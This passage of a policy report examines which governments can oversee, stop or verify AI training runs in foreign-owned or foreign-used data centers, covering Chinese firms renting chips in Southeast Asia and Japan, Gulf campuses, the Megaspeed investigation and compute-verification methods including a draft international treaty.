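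There is less precedent for an order to *limit* a run, for example to a certain number of chips. The nearest case did not involve a government order. In September 2025, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services and left others running. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. A provider can thus restrict some of a customer's services without reading its files, at least when journalists have already found out what the customer is doing.

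An order to stop a training run resembles the cut-offs. Microsoft suspended Nayara's services within four days of the EU's decision, so a provider with enough to lose can act quickly. But a developer that has saved its progress can continue the run elsewhere. Midway through training, a model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly 14 terabytes, including the extra numbers needed to resume. The customer could copy that in a little over three hours over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The CLOUD Act's duty to preserve data is a useful model, but preserving a copy for investigators doesn't stop the customer from taking another one, so a stop order would also have to block the transfer.

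In a dispute over data, one government can demand what another forbids. By contrast, if Washington orders an American operator to stop a run in Malaysia, the operator can obey without breaking Malaysian law, unless Malaysia has ordered it to continue or forbidden it to comply. Malaysia could pass a law like the EU's ban on complying with US sanctions on Iran. It could also take over the building, but it would then need the operator's passwords, engineers and spare parts to keep the run going.

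Several governments may therefore each be able to stop a training run, while none can guarantee that it continues. This suits anyone who mainly wants a way to halt dangerous training, but it is much less attractive to a host country, because a foreign government can use the same power in a dispute over sanctions or trade. Frequent use of that power gives customers more reason to find suppliers beyond those governments' reach. In October 2025 Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

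## Foreign-owned and foreign-used data centers: how common they are and what has happened in them

Governments can clash over a data center in this way only if a foreign company owns it, runs it or rents computing power from it. No government publishes a full count of these data centers. Researchers compiled the available figures from news reports, company announcements and cloud providers' websites, and each set measures something slightly different.

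### 775 projects outside the United States

The estimate that US companies operate about half of the data centers abroad comes from a dataset that Richardson and colleagues compiled in 2024. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They used the answers only to find published sources, and checked everything they recorded by hand. If the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and trade databases. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

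The question probably shaped the sample, because governments like to call their national projects sovereign, while a company that rents a data hall in Johor to a Chinese customer has no reason to use the word. The search also ended in the third quarter of 2024, before several of the deals described below.

| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
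| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the total value, so on average they are worth about four times as much as the rest. The American lead is greater among projects that reportedly involve AI.

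The biggest weakness in these figures is that Richardson and colleagues found no operator for more than half of the projects (the last row), partly because planned data centers often haven't announced one. The US share of the value could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the unidentified operators are American, to 84%, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, US companies have about 75% of the value.

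The 12% of projects with other foreign operators number about 93 but account for less than half a percent of the value, or under $2 billion. Some are no doubt small, but others may have no published price. The Singapore operator in the hypothetical Malaysian cluster would fall into this group, so the dataset provides very little evidence of how common that arrangement is.

Richardson and colleagues write that foreign companies operated about 53% of the value. That figure counts everything Chinese companies operate as foreign, although four of their five percentage points are inside China. The foreign share should be about 49%, and the share operated by companies in their own country should be about 15%. This correction doesn't change the main finding.

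### What investment value can stand for

Investment value is a better guide to computing power than the number of projects, because a project count gives a ministry's server room the same weight as a billion-dollar campus. But an announced investment may include land, buildings, power lines and years of future spending. If one billion-dollar project spends 60% of its budget on AI chips and another spends 10%, the first has about six times the AI compute. Richardson and colleagues also note that bulk discounts and differences in wages and shipping costs affect how much compute an investment buys.

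Some of the money will never be spent. Reports described serious setbacks, such as delays, cancellations or a lack of customers, for 12% of all the projects and 30% of those in Malaysia. Investment value also doesn't show who the customer is, because a campus run by an American company counts as American whether it serves a Chinese developer or the local tax office.

Richardson and colleagues nevertheless use the figure to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over. They take a market research firm's estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and add the American-operated share of the rest:

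0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76.

If every unidentified operator were American, the result would be 93%. The 54% comes from a count of "hyperscale" data centers, those of the largest cloud and internet companies, so it doesn't cover all compute. China's share is probably underestimated, because Chinese projects disclose less. The estimate is good enough to show that the United States has a possible legal claim over most of the world's compute, but not precise enough to distinguish 70% from 80%.

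Every AI project in the dataset for which Richardson and colleagues could find the chip type used American-designed processors. Chip supply may therefore be the only leverage the United States has over a cluster in India or South Korea with no American operator.

### Cloud regions, providers and chip makers

The Oxford census by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú, published as a working paper in June 2025, counts cloud regions rather than measuring investment value. It covers nine providers with about 70% of the global market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. The data came from the providers' websites and customer menus, which list the chips on offer in each region. Like the 2023 survey, the census shows which chips a region has but not how many, a limit that the OECD's *The geography of AI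 compute* acknowledges.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips, in 33 countries. Of these 132 regions, the United States had 26, China 22, the EU 27 and other countries 57. Only 24 of the 33 countries had chips suited to training. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

American companies ran 87 of the AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Nvidia made most of the chips, regardless of who ran the region.

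The counts by territory and by provider together show that at least 78 of the 132 AI regions, or 59%, belonged to a provider from another country. Even if American companies ran all 26 regions in the United States, they had at least 61 abroad, or 58% of all those outside the country. By the same reasoning, Chinese companies had at least 17 outside China.

This is higher than the 49% in the other dataset, partly because of which providers the census covers. It includes nine large companies, six of them American or Chinese, which would be foreign in most countries. It leaves out smaller local clouds, private clusters and specialised companies such as Megaspeed. The census is good evidence that countries that rely on the big public clouds usually rely on foreign ones, but it doesn't measure how much of the compute in a country is foreign-run.

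### Owners and renters

Newer figures on ownership are more precise but don't account for location, so a chip that Microsoft owns counts the same in Ohio as in Johor. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures come closer to measuring legal control than either census does, and they show that control becoming more concentrated in American companies. Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Owners* that it tracks ownership rather than use, and that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on.

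Foreign use is the hardest to measure. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, so the usual foreign customer is outside the United States and rents from an American company. But that figure covers all cloud services, from accounting software to AI training.

Estimates for Chinese customers vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, estimates that Chinese companies can rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). That would be more than a third of all the compute available to them and over 1,300 times the November 2026 rule's licence threshold. A month later, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gave bounds of 670,000 and 9 million.

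The difference is mostly due to missing records. ChinaTalk started with the few clusters whose size the press had reported, guessed the sizes of the other known clusters, and multiplied the total to account for undiscovered ones. It also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, but none would say. The providers should be able to work out at least a rough answer, since they know who pays them, but no law requires them to publish it.

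ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies probably can't use the rented compute for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. This is right about combining scattered clusters into one, but much less convincing for a single large cluster, where the customer's distance hardly matters. Several reports describe Chinese companies training this way.

### Gulf campuses with American partners

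The Gulf states are the clearest case of the United States settling terms before most of the chips arrived. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have needed American licences for advanced chips since November 2023, so neither could build a very large cluster without US approval. According to The Decoder, the UAE excluded Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia and Microsoft products.

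The main company on the Emirati side is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under an agreement that both governments backed. In May 2025, G42 and several American companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia set up its own company, Humain, the same month.

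| Role | Stargate UAE, as announced in 2025 | Humain, as announced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the site | G42 | Humain, owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund |
| Operates the compute | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain, with American partners such as Amazon at some sites |
| Rents or uses it | OpenAI and customers in the region | Saudi customers and American companies such as xAI |
| Chips approved for the local company in November 2025 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42 | The same number for Humain |

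Even if a GB300 counted for no more than the older B200, each approval would total about 1.26 billion TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary country 790 million TPP over three years. The Trump administration let one company in each country have more than the Biden administration planned to allow the whole country, but only after deciding it trusted the company. These approvals are more than a year old, and later licences may have changed the numbers.

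The Commerce Department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. It didn't publish the licences, which US law generally keeps confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check how often the companies report, or whether they have to turn away Chinese customers who want to rent the chips.

The UAE and the United States are both well placed to learn what runs at Stargate UAE. The UAE has the usual powers of a host country and close ties to the company building the site. The United States can ask OpenAI and Oracle, whose staff are due to run the machines. The UAE could also stop the work by closing the site, and the United States could do so by ordering the operators to leave or withholding new chips. At Humain's own sites, American access depends more on the terms of the licence.

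So far, the United States has used its power most clearly by withholding chips. Six months passed between the announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus and the approval of G42's own chips. Control over supply gave Washington a strong bargaining position, but that position weakens with each delivery. Once the chips are installed, Washington can still threaten to withhold the next generation, but a sovereign fund that has already paid for 35,000 chips has more computing power to rely on than a start-up waiting for its first.

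### INF Tech in Indonesia and Tencent in Japan

In Southeast Asia and Japan, many deals went ahead without any such negotiation because the rentals themselves were legal and didn't require US government permission.

In November 2025, as Tan recounts, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. According to the Journal, the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought the servers from Aivres, a California company partly owned by the blacklisted Chinese group Inspur. The case closely resembles the hypothetical Malaysian cluster. Indosat isn't a Chinese company, so the sale passed the headquarters test. The Affiliates Rule wouldn't have applied to Aivres even while it was in force, because it covers only foreign companies.

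A month later Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, reportedly agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. The Financial Times reported that the provider was Datasection and that the chips were in Osaka. The price works out to $80,000 per chip over the life of the contract.

INF Tech's rental is about 7 times the November 2026 threshold of 12 million TPP, and Tencent's is 45 times. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as 2.5 H100s, which gives multiples of about 8 and 49. The choice of conversion doesn't affect whether either rental needs a licence.

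Tencent's contract in Japan shows the risk of relying on friendly host countries. Japan was in the most favored group under the AI Diffusion Rule and isn't among the five countries that the United States now considers at high risk of diversion, so only the test of where the customer is headquartered covers the contract. A rule based on location would have covered INF Tech's much smaller cluster but not Tencent's.

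These two customers were not unusual. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. It is less clear how many succeeded.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and an American operator in Johor

Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, trained their latest language models in foreign-owned data centers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechSpot's summary of a Financial Times report. In April 2025, the United States tightened controls on the weaker chips that Nvidia had been selling in China. This led the companies to begin training abroad in earnest, on better chips that they rented.

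ByteDance gets some of its compute from an American company, Oracle, through a cluster in Johor. ChinaTalk describes this cluster as the largest single uncertainty in its estimate of Chinese rentals. It also mentions reports that ByteDance has worked with Nvidia through another rental company, Aolani Cloud.

The Oracle cluster is perhaps the best test of the idea that governments can oversee compute through operators. The chips and the operator are American, and the Chinese customer is one of the best-known technology companies in the world. The US government clearly had jurisdiction over Oracle as an American company. It could have demanded Oracle's business records, or attached conditions to the chip shipments if it had required a licence for Malaysia. American officials may have learned a good deal in private, but the government had no rule requiring Oracle to act differently and set no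 general limit on such rentals until November 2026.

Malaysia acted no faster, although it had territorial jurisdiction over the same cluster and could have required the operator to name its customers. Its trade minister was still considering a disclosure law in November 2026. China's government probably had the best access to information, because it can question ByteDance, but it had no reason to stop a Chinese company from obtaining better chips.

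### The Megaspeed investigation

The authorities investigated Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, because they suspected that restricted chips had gone to China, a concern that went beyond renting. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) says that Commerce noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened an investigation in 2024. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore opened a separate investigation in February 2025 into whether someone had made false declarations when buying servers.

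The month after Commerce asked for its sales records, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American and Singapore officials checked Megaspeed in June 2025 and also interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

After that, nothing visible happened for well over a year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report that the Commerce inquiry stalled after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says Commerce paused the inquiry at the Justice Department's request. The two accounts are compatible, and prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand back from a criminal case. The official statement doesn't mention a pause or the lawyer. As of 11 November 2026,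 no one had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia.

The United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Speedmatrix later that month, about 17 months after the visit in Singapore. Nvidia's "no sell" decision had presumably stopped direct sales much earlier, but it did not affect chips already installed. Under the assumptions used throughout this report, ten thousand H100s could have completed about 17 training runs at the EU's threshold in those 17 months.

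Nvidia's part in the affair is also a reason not to leave such checks to the chip maker. Its records and its refusal to sell were the investigators' most useful tools, but it stood to lose a large customer. Stan reports that Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November over a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed in August 2025. Whether or not the relationship affected any sale, a regulator would want someone other than the seller to decide which customers deserve suspicion.

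American prosecutors have brought more cases over chips that were allegedly smuggled across a border than over chips rented abroad. According to the joint statement, six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration have led to charges against 17 defendants. Smuggling leaves evidence such as false customs papers and missing servers, but prosecutors could cite no export rule that a Chinese company broke by openly renting chips in Johor before November 2026.

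The table lists who could have acted in each Asian case. In each one, China could have learned of the use from its own companies.

| Case | Who else could have learned of the use | Who could have stopped it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Indonesia | Indonesia, from the operator; the US, by asking the sellers | Indonesia, if a statute allowed; the US only by threatening supply | Needs a US licence to continue after 17 February 2027 |
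| Tencent in Japan | Japan, from the provider | Japan, if a statute allowed; the US only by threatening supply | The same |
| ByteDance with Oracle in Malaysia | Malaysia and the US, both from Oracle | Malaysia, if a statute allowed; the US, through a rule binding Oracle | The same |
| Megaspeed in Singapore and Malaysia | Singapore, Malaysia and the US, from company records and visits | Singapore and Malaysia by order; the US by cutting off supply | On the US blacklist; Malaysia preparing to tell operators not to serve it |

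In the first three cases, the public learned of the use from newspapers rather than from any government. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier, but a regulator can't easily act on secret intelligence, and a host country may never see it.

### Suppliers and lenders react first

The November 2026 rule began to affect these arrangements before BIS could have decided many licence applications. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told partners in the region about a temporary halt to shipments. The rule doesn't ban the shipments, but a supplier that is unsure whether it needs a licence has good reason to wait.

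Banks have been cautious too. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that four named loans worth $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The loans are for Asian data center projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. No one had reported a cancelled deal, but lenders now want contract clauses to protect them if export controls interfere.

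Lending against a data center with a single Chinese tenant is risky if an American agency can refuse the tenant's licence. The bank therefore has to ask who the tenant is and who owns it, the same questions BIS wants the operator to ask. The bank can also ask them earlier, before construction starts. This gives the United States influence over a project in which no American company takes part, although a bank will be satisfied once it expects to be repaid, whatever the chips are used for.

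The effect could be large because the region's industry depends heavily on Chinese demand. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia. As recently as August, Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) found Chinese cloud companies and data center operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. If these companies operate the sites themselves, the headquarters test covers their chip purchases as well as their rentals, and the host country no longer has a local operator to question.

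### Foreign-owned compute inside the United States

A foreign company can also own compute in the United States. Suppose the Chinese group in the hypothetical case sets up a subsidiary in Delaware, buys 4,000 H100s from an American server maker and installs them in Ohio. The sale needs no licence because it is not an export, whereas buying the same chips for use in Malaysia would require one. Engineers in Shenzhen could use the Ohio cluster over the network, and the company could then send the finished model to China.

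The best-documented example is Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer in Santa Clara owned by the Emirati company G42. G42 announced it in July 2023 with Cerebras, a Californian maker of very large AI chips. G42 paid for the machine and Cerebras ran it. G42's researchers and their partners used it to train Jais, an Arabic language model with 13 billion parameters. They didn't need an export licence to use the machine in California, but shipping the same hardware to Abu Dhabi would have required one from November 2023. Cerebras presented the location as a safeguard because an American company would operate the machine under American law.

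That is a reasonable argument. The United States could have learned about the work from Cerebras or with a search warrant, and could have stopped it with a court order. It had no evident reason to do either, because Jais was tiny by frontier standards, at roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP, and its developers published it.

The safeguard is weaker when the foreign owner also runs the machines. The United States still has full territorial jurisdiction over the building, but it can use that jurisdiction only if someone knows there is a reason to investigate. The 2023 order that would have required owners to report very large clusters is no longer in force, and a cluster of 4,000 H100s would have been far too small to qualify anyway. This leaves the United States in much the same position as Malaysia was in with Speedmatrix, with full physical power over the site but hardly any rules about its use.

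The US government has some power over foreign investors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and of land near sensitive sites, and the president can cancel a deal. In June 2022 MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and installed computers there to mine cryptocurrency. The committee learned of the purchase from a public tip and investigated. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne to remove its equipment and sell the land.

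The order is a rare public example of a government shutting down foreign-owned compute on its own territory. It came nearly two years after the purchase and depended on both the owner's nationality and the site's distance from the base. The machines were for mining rather than AI, and the order concerned what someone might do from the site with specialised equipment. The committee has traditionally had little authority over new data centers built by foreign companies, so it would have had much less basis for acting against a Chinese-owned AI cluster built in Ohio, well away from any base.

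## Verifying frontier training runs

A government that limits training has to check whether developers comply. For example, it might forbid runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer might report that its latest model took 8 × 10²⁵. The verifier, meaning the government or international body that checks the claim, needs to know where the large clusters are, who uses them and how much compute the run consumed. It also needs some assurance that the developer didn't do part of the training on an undeclared cluster.

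### What site access and company records can show

| What the verifier must establish | Evidence from physical access | Evidence from authority over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large clusters are | Confirms that declared chips are present | Sales, import, building and electricity records |
| Who uses each cluster | Very little | Contracts, payments and ownership records |
| How much compute a run used | The most the site could have done, and signs of the type of work | Code, logs and saved copies of the model |
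| That no undeclared cluster exists | Confirms or dispels a suspicion about a particular building | Gaps between the chips made and the chips declared |

Finding clusters and measuring runs require both kinds of evidence, while identifying the user is almost entirely a matter of legal authority.

Neither kind of evidence can fully rule out an undeclared cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located only 15% of the 20.2 million in specific buildings. That search covered only large sites and public sources, so a government with access to customs and electricity records should do much better. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

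A verifier can look for hidden data centers by satellite without anyone's consent. This works fairly well above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because a site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin because it comes from one open-source classifier, which found every larger site in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. Aircraft give a closer view but need permission to enter the host country's airspace, and a verifier needs the help of the country's power companies to get electricity records.

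How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the compute limit. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, 10²⁵ in a month and 10²⁶ in nearly ten months. Dozens of technicians are much more likely to let a secret out over ten months than over three days.

### Laws that follow the market or the developer

Three existing laws avoid most of this work because they regulate the developer regardless of where it trained the model. The EU's AI Act covers developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models, and the New York law also requires some link to the state. The table gives their main terms.

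| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Yearly revenue that triggers the main duties | None | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Notice of a large run | To the European Commission within two weeks | None | None |
| Report of a serious incident | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
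| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In effect | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

The EU's two-week notification period starts on the day the developer passes the threshold or learns that it will, so notice may come before training ends. The Commission can also change the threshold under Article 51(3) of the Act, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The two state laws are less secure than the EU's because Congress could override them.

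The EU's power comes from the value of its market. If an American developer trains a model in Malaysia and sells access to it in France, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and fine the developer, although it has no authority over the Malaysian data center. But the EU AI Act generally doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally. California covers that case better, since large developers there must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

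All three laws depend on the developer's own figures. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check reported training compute or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run.

A developer can calculate the figure in two ways. It can work from its chips and the hours they ran, as in the earlier calculations. Or it can use the size of the model, since training takes about six operations for each parameter (the adjustable numbers in the model) and each token, or piece of text, that it processes. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

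6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta published the model, so anyone can count its parameters, but outsiders have to rely on Meta's own figure for the number of training tokens. If a developer publishes neither the model nor the details, the calculation based on chips is easier to check, using the cloud provider's bills. A regulator in Brussels or Sacramento would have to get those bills from the provider, which may be in another country. The laws still give employees and rivals grounds to accuse a dishonest developer, and a large company risks a lot by lying about a run that hundreds of its staff worked on.

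### Accounting for chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart ask what countries could do if they didn't trust each other's developers, or each other. They assume that the cheater may be a government willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. In their basic method, each country declares its data centers and registers the chips in them. Inspectors then count the chips, and cameras and guards at the exits make sure none leave.

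The next step is to show that the known chips aren't doing a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call one approach "compute accounting". The operator records what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of the record as it can, and the unconfirmed chip-hours must be too few for a forbidden run. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000, so the verifier has to confirm more than 90% of the month's work to rule one out. Over a whole year, it would have to confirm more than 99%, because the operator could spread the run across the year. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP allows ten times as many unconfirmed chip-hours, so the verifier would need to confirm about 92% of the year's work.

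A verifier can check the record of a training run by repeating part of the run. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and notes which data came next. The verifier picks some of the intervals between copies at random, repeats the training from the copy at the start of each, and compares the result with the next saved copy. Repeating 1% of a run takes about 1% of its compute. The verifier should also time the work, because an operator might claim that a job took ten hours when it took six and use the other four for something else.

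When a verifier repeats part of a training run, the result rarely matches the original exactly, even if the developer is honest. Computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how such differences between chips build up over a run until the final models differ. *OVIG* (2026) therefore proposes accepting small differences up to a limit set by experiment. In tests of a similar system, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that the errors in repeated training were well within an acceptable tolerance, although they grew as the repeated stretch got longer. Rounding therefore looks manageable. Finding somewhere to repeat the training is harder, because the verifier needs the developer's code and data, and both sides have to trust that the data center won't leak them.

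A cruder method, which needs no code, is to limit communication between chips. Training needs much more of it than answering questions in text does. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve users, but they would be too poorly connected to train a large model together efficiently. A single group of H100s would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and six years to reach 10²⁵. However, slow connections also hamper legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods may need less communication.

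| Method | Needs entry to the site? | Needs the developer's code? | Readiness, according to Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and a chip register | No | No | Less than a year |
| Counting chips | Yes | No | Less than a year |
| Joint monitoring of the exits | Yes | No | Less than two years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Yes | No | Minor changes to existing equipment |
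| Repeating declared work | Not necessarily | Yes | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Yes, to install it | Depends on the design | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit |

The secure processor would sit with the AI chip in a tamper-proof box and report on what the chip does, which is a form of on-chip attestation. It could eventually replace many visits, but only if each country believed the other hadn't hidden a weakness in it.

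### A draft treaty with inspectors on site

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, have written a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers concede that the political will for it doesn't exist.

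The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The computing threshold in the November 2026 US rule on remote access is about 47 times as high. Each country would have 120 days to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and send the coalition a register of every chip. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands, provided inspectors could reach them, for example because they are within 12 hours of an international airport. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely.

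| Size of training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold for the EU's strict requirements, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit by mid-2025. The draft would therefore end frontier training as companies practise it today.

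Countries would accept continuous verification at the declared facilities. This could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeats of declared work. If the coalition's technical body decided that these methods couldn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This fallback is important because it works with today's technology. It also gives operators a good reason to help the inspectors, since they would lose the use of their chips if verification failed.

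The draft allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" of suspected hidden sites a year in each country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then other countries' officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. However, the whole Executive Council would have to agree to each inspection, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. If China suspected a hidden cluster in Nevada, the United States could veto the visit. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep their own intelligence services, but the inspections would be weakest in the two countries that matter most.

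### When host, owner and customer belong to different states

At the hypothetical Malaysian cluster, foreign inspectors need Malaysia's consent to enter the hall or install cameras. The Singapore firm that owns and runs the chips has to open its servers, either voluntarily or because the Malaysian or Singapore government compels it. The code and data belong to the customer, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, so inspectors also need its cooperation and perhaps its parent's. If China forbade the parent to hand over the code and data, Malaysia could still shut the cluster down, but it couldn't verify the run.

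The draft treaty makes the country where a site is located responsible for granting access to it. The treaty is less clear about who must report a training run, because it requires each country to report runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", and all three countries in this example have some claim to jurisdiction over the run. They might all report it, or each might assume that another had done so. A final treaty should make one of them responsible for reporting, and the host seems the best choice because it can stop the work if the report doesn't arrive. The customer's home country should then be required to make the customer supply the code.

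The draft is clearer about banned research. If a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, the draft makes each country responsible for its part.

### An American developer in a Gulf data center

Suppose an American developer rents 20,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Abu Dhabi for 90 days from the Emirati firm that owns and runs the data center. The developer says it trained a new model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used the remaining time for small experiments. The contract provides 43.2 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the declared run accounts for about 25 million of those chip-hours. If the developer secretly used a third of the remaining chip-hours on the same model, the total would pass 10²⁶ FLOP and California's law would apply to it.

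| Evidence | United Arab Emirates alone | United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Yes, by inspection | Nvidia's sales records and any reports the export licence requires |
| Chip-hours rented | Yes, from the local firm | Yes, from the developer's invoices |
| Power use and network traffic | Yes, at the site | Rough signs of power use from satellites |
| Code, data and training logs | Only if the developer keeps them in the country and a statute allows access | Yes, from the developer, if it has a legal basis to demand them |
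| Sensors and cameras in the data center | Yes, if a statute allows | Only with Emirati consent |
| Other clusters in the country | Import, building and electricity records | Satellites, sales records and intelligence |

Each government can calculate the most computation the developer could have done, but on its own, neither can easily catch a careful lie about what the developer did. The developer's logs might falsely list thousands of small experiments. American officials could read the logs and repeat some of the experiments, but they couldn't see whether the chips had run them. The Emirati authorities could see from the network traffic that all 20,000 chips worked together for 80 days, but they wouldn't know that this contradicted the logs. The two governments would find the lie by comparing the logs with the traffic.

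Cooperation could start with the export licence, which can require site visits and regular reports, as the United States did in its Validated End User programme. The confidential Gulf licences may already include some of these requirements. Bernabei and colleagues warned in 2024 that the UAE and Saudi Arabia might be reluctant to join an American-led regime that held back their own AI industries. They would probably accept checks on an American customer more readily than limits on themselves.

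A third government has far less to go on. China could photograph the site from space and read the developer's public statements, but it would need Emirati consent to enter and American help to obtain the logs. It might also suspect the other two of hiding the run together. For China to trust the result, its own inspectors would have to take part, as they would under the draft treaty. (The draft would have banned this particular run anyway, since it is 80 times the upper limit.)

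### Trade secrets and military sites

Developers object that a foreign inspector who can check their code can also steal it. The worry is serious because the model in the Gulf example could be worth billions of dollars and the inspectors might come from a rival country.

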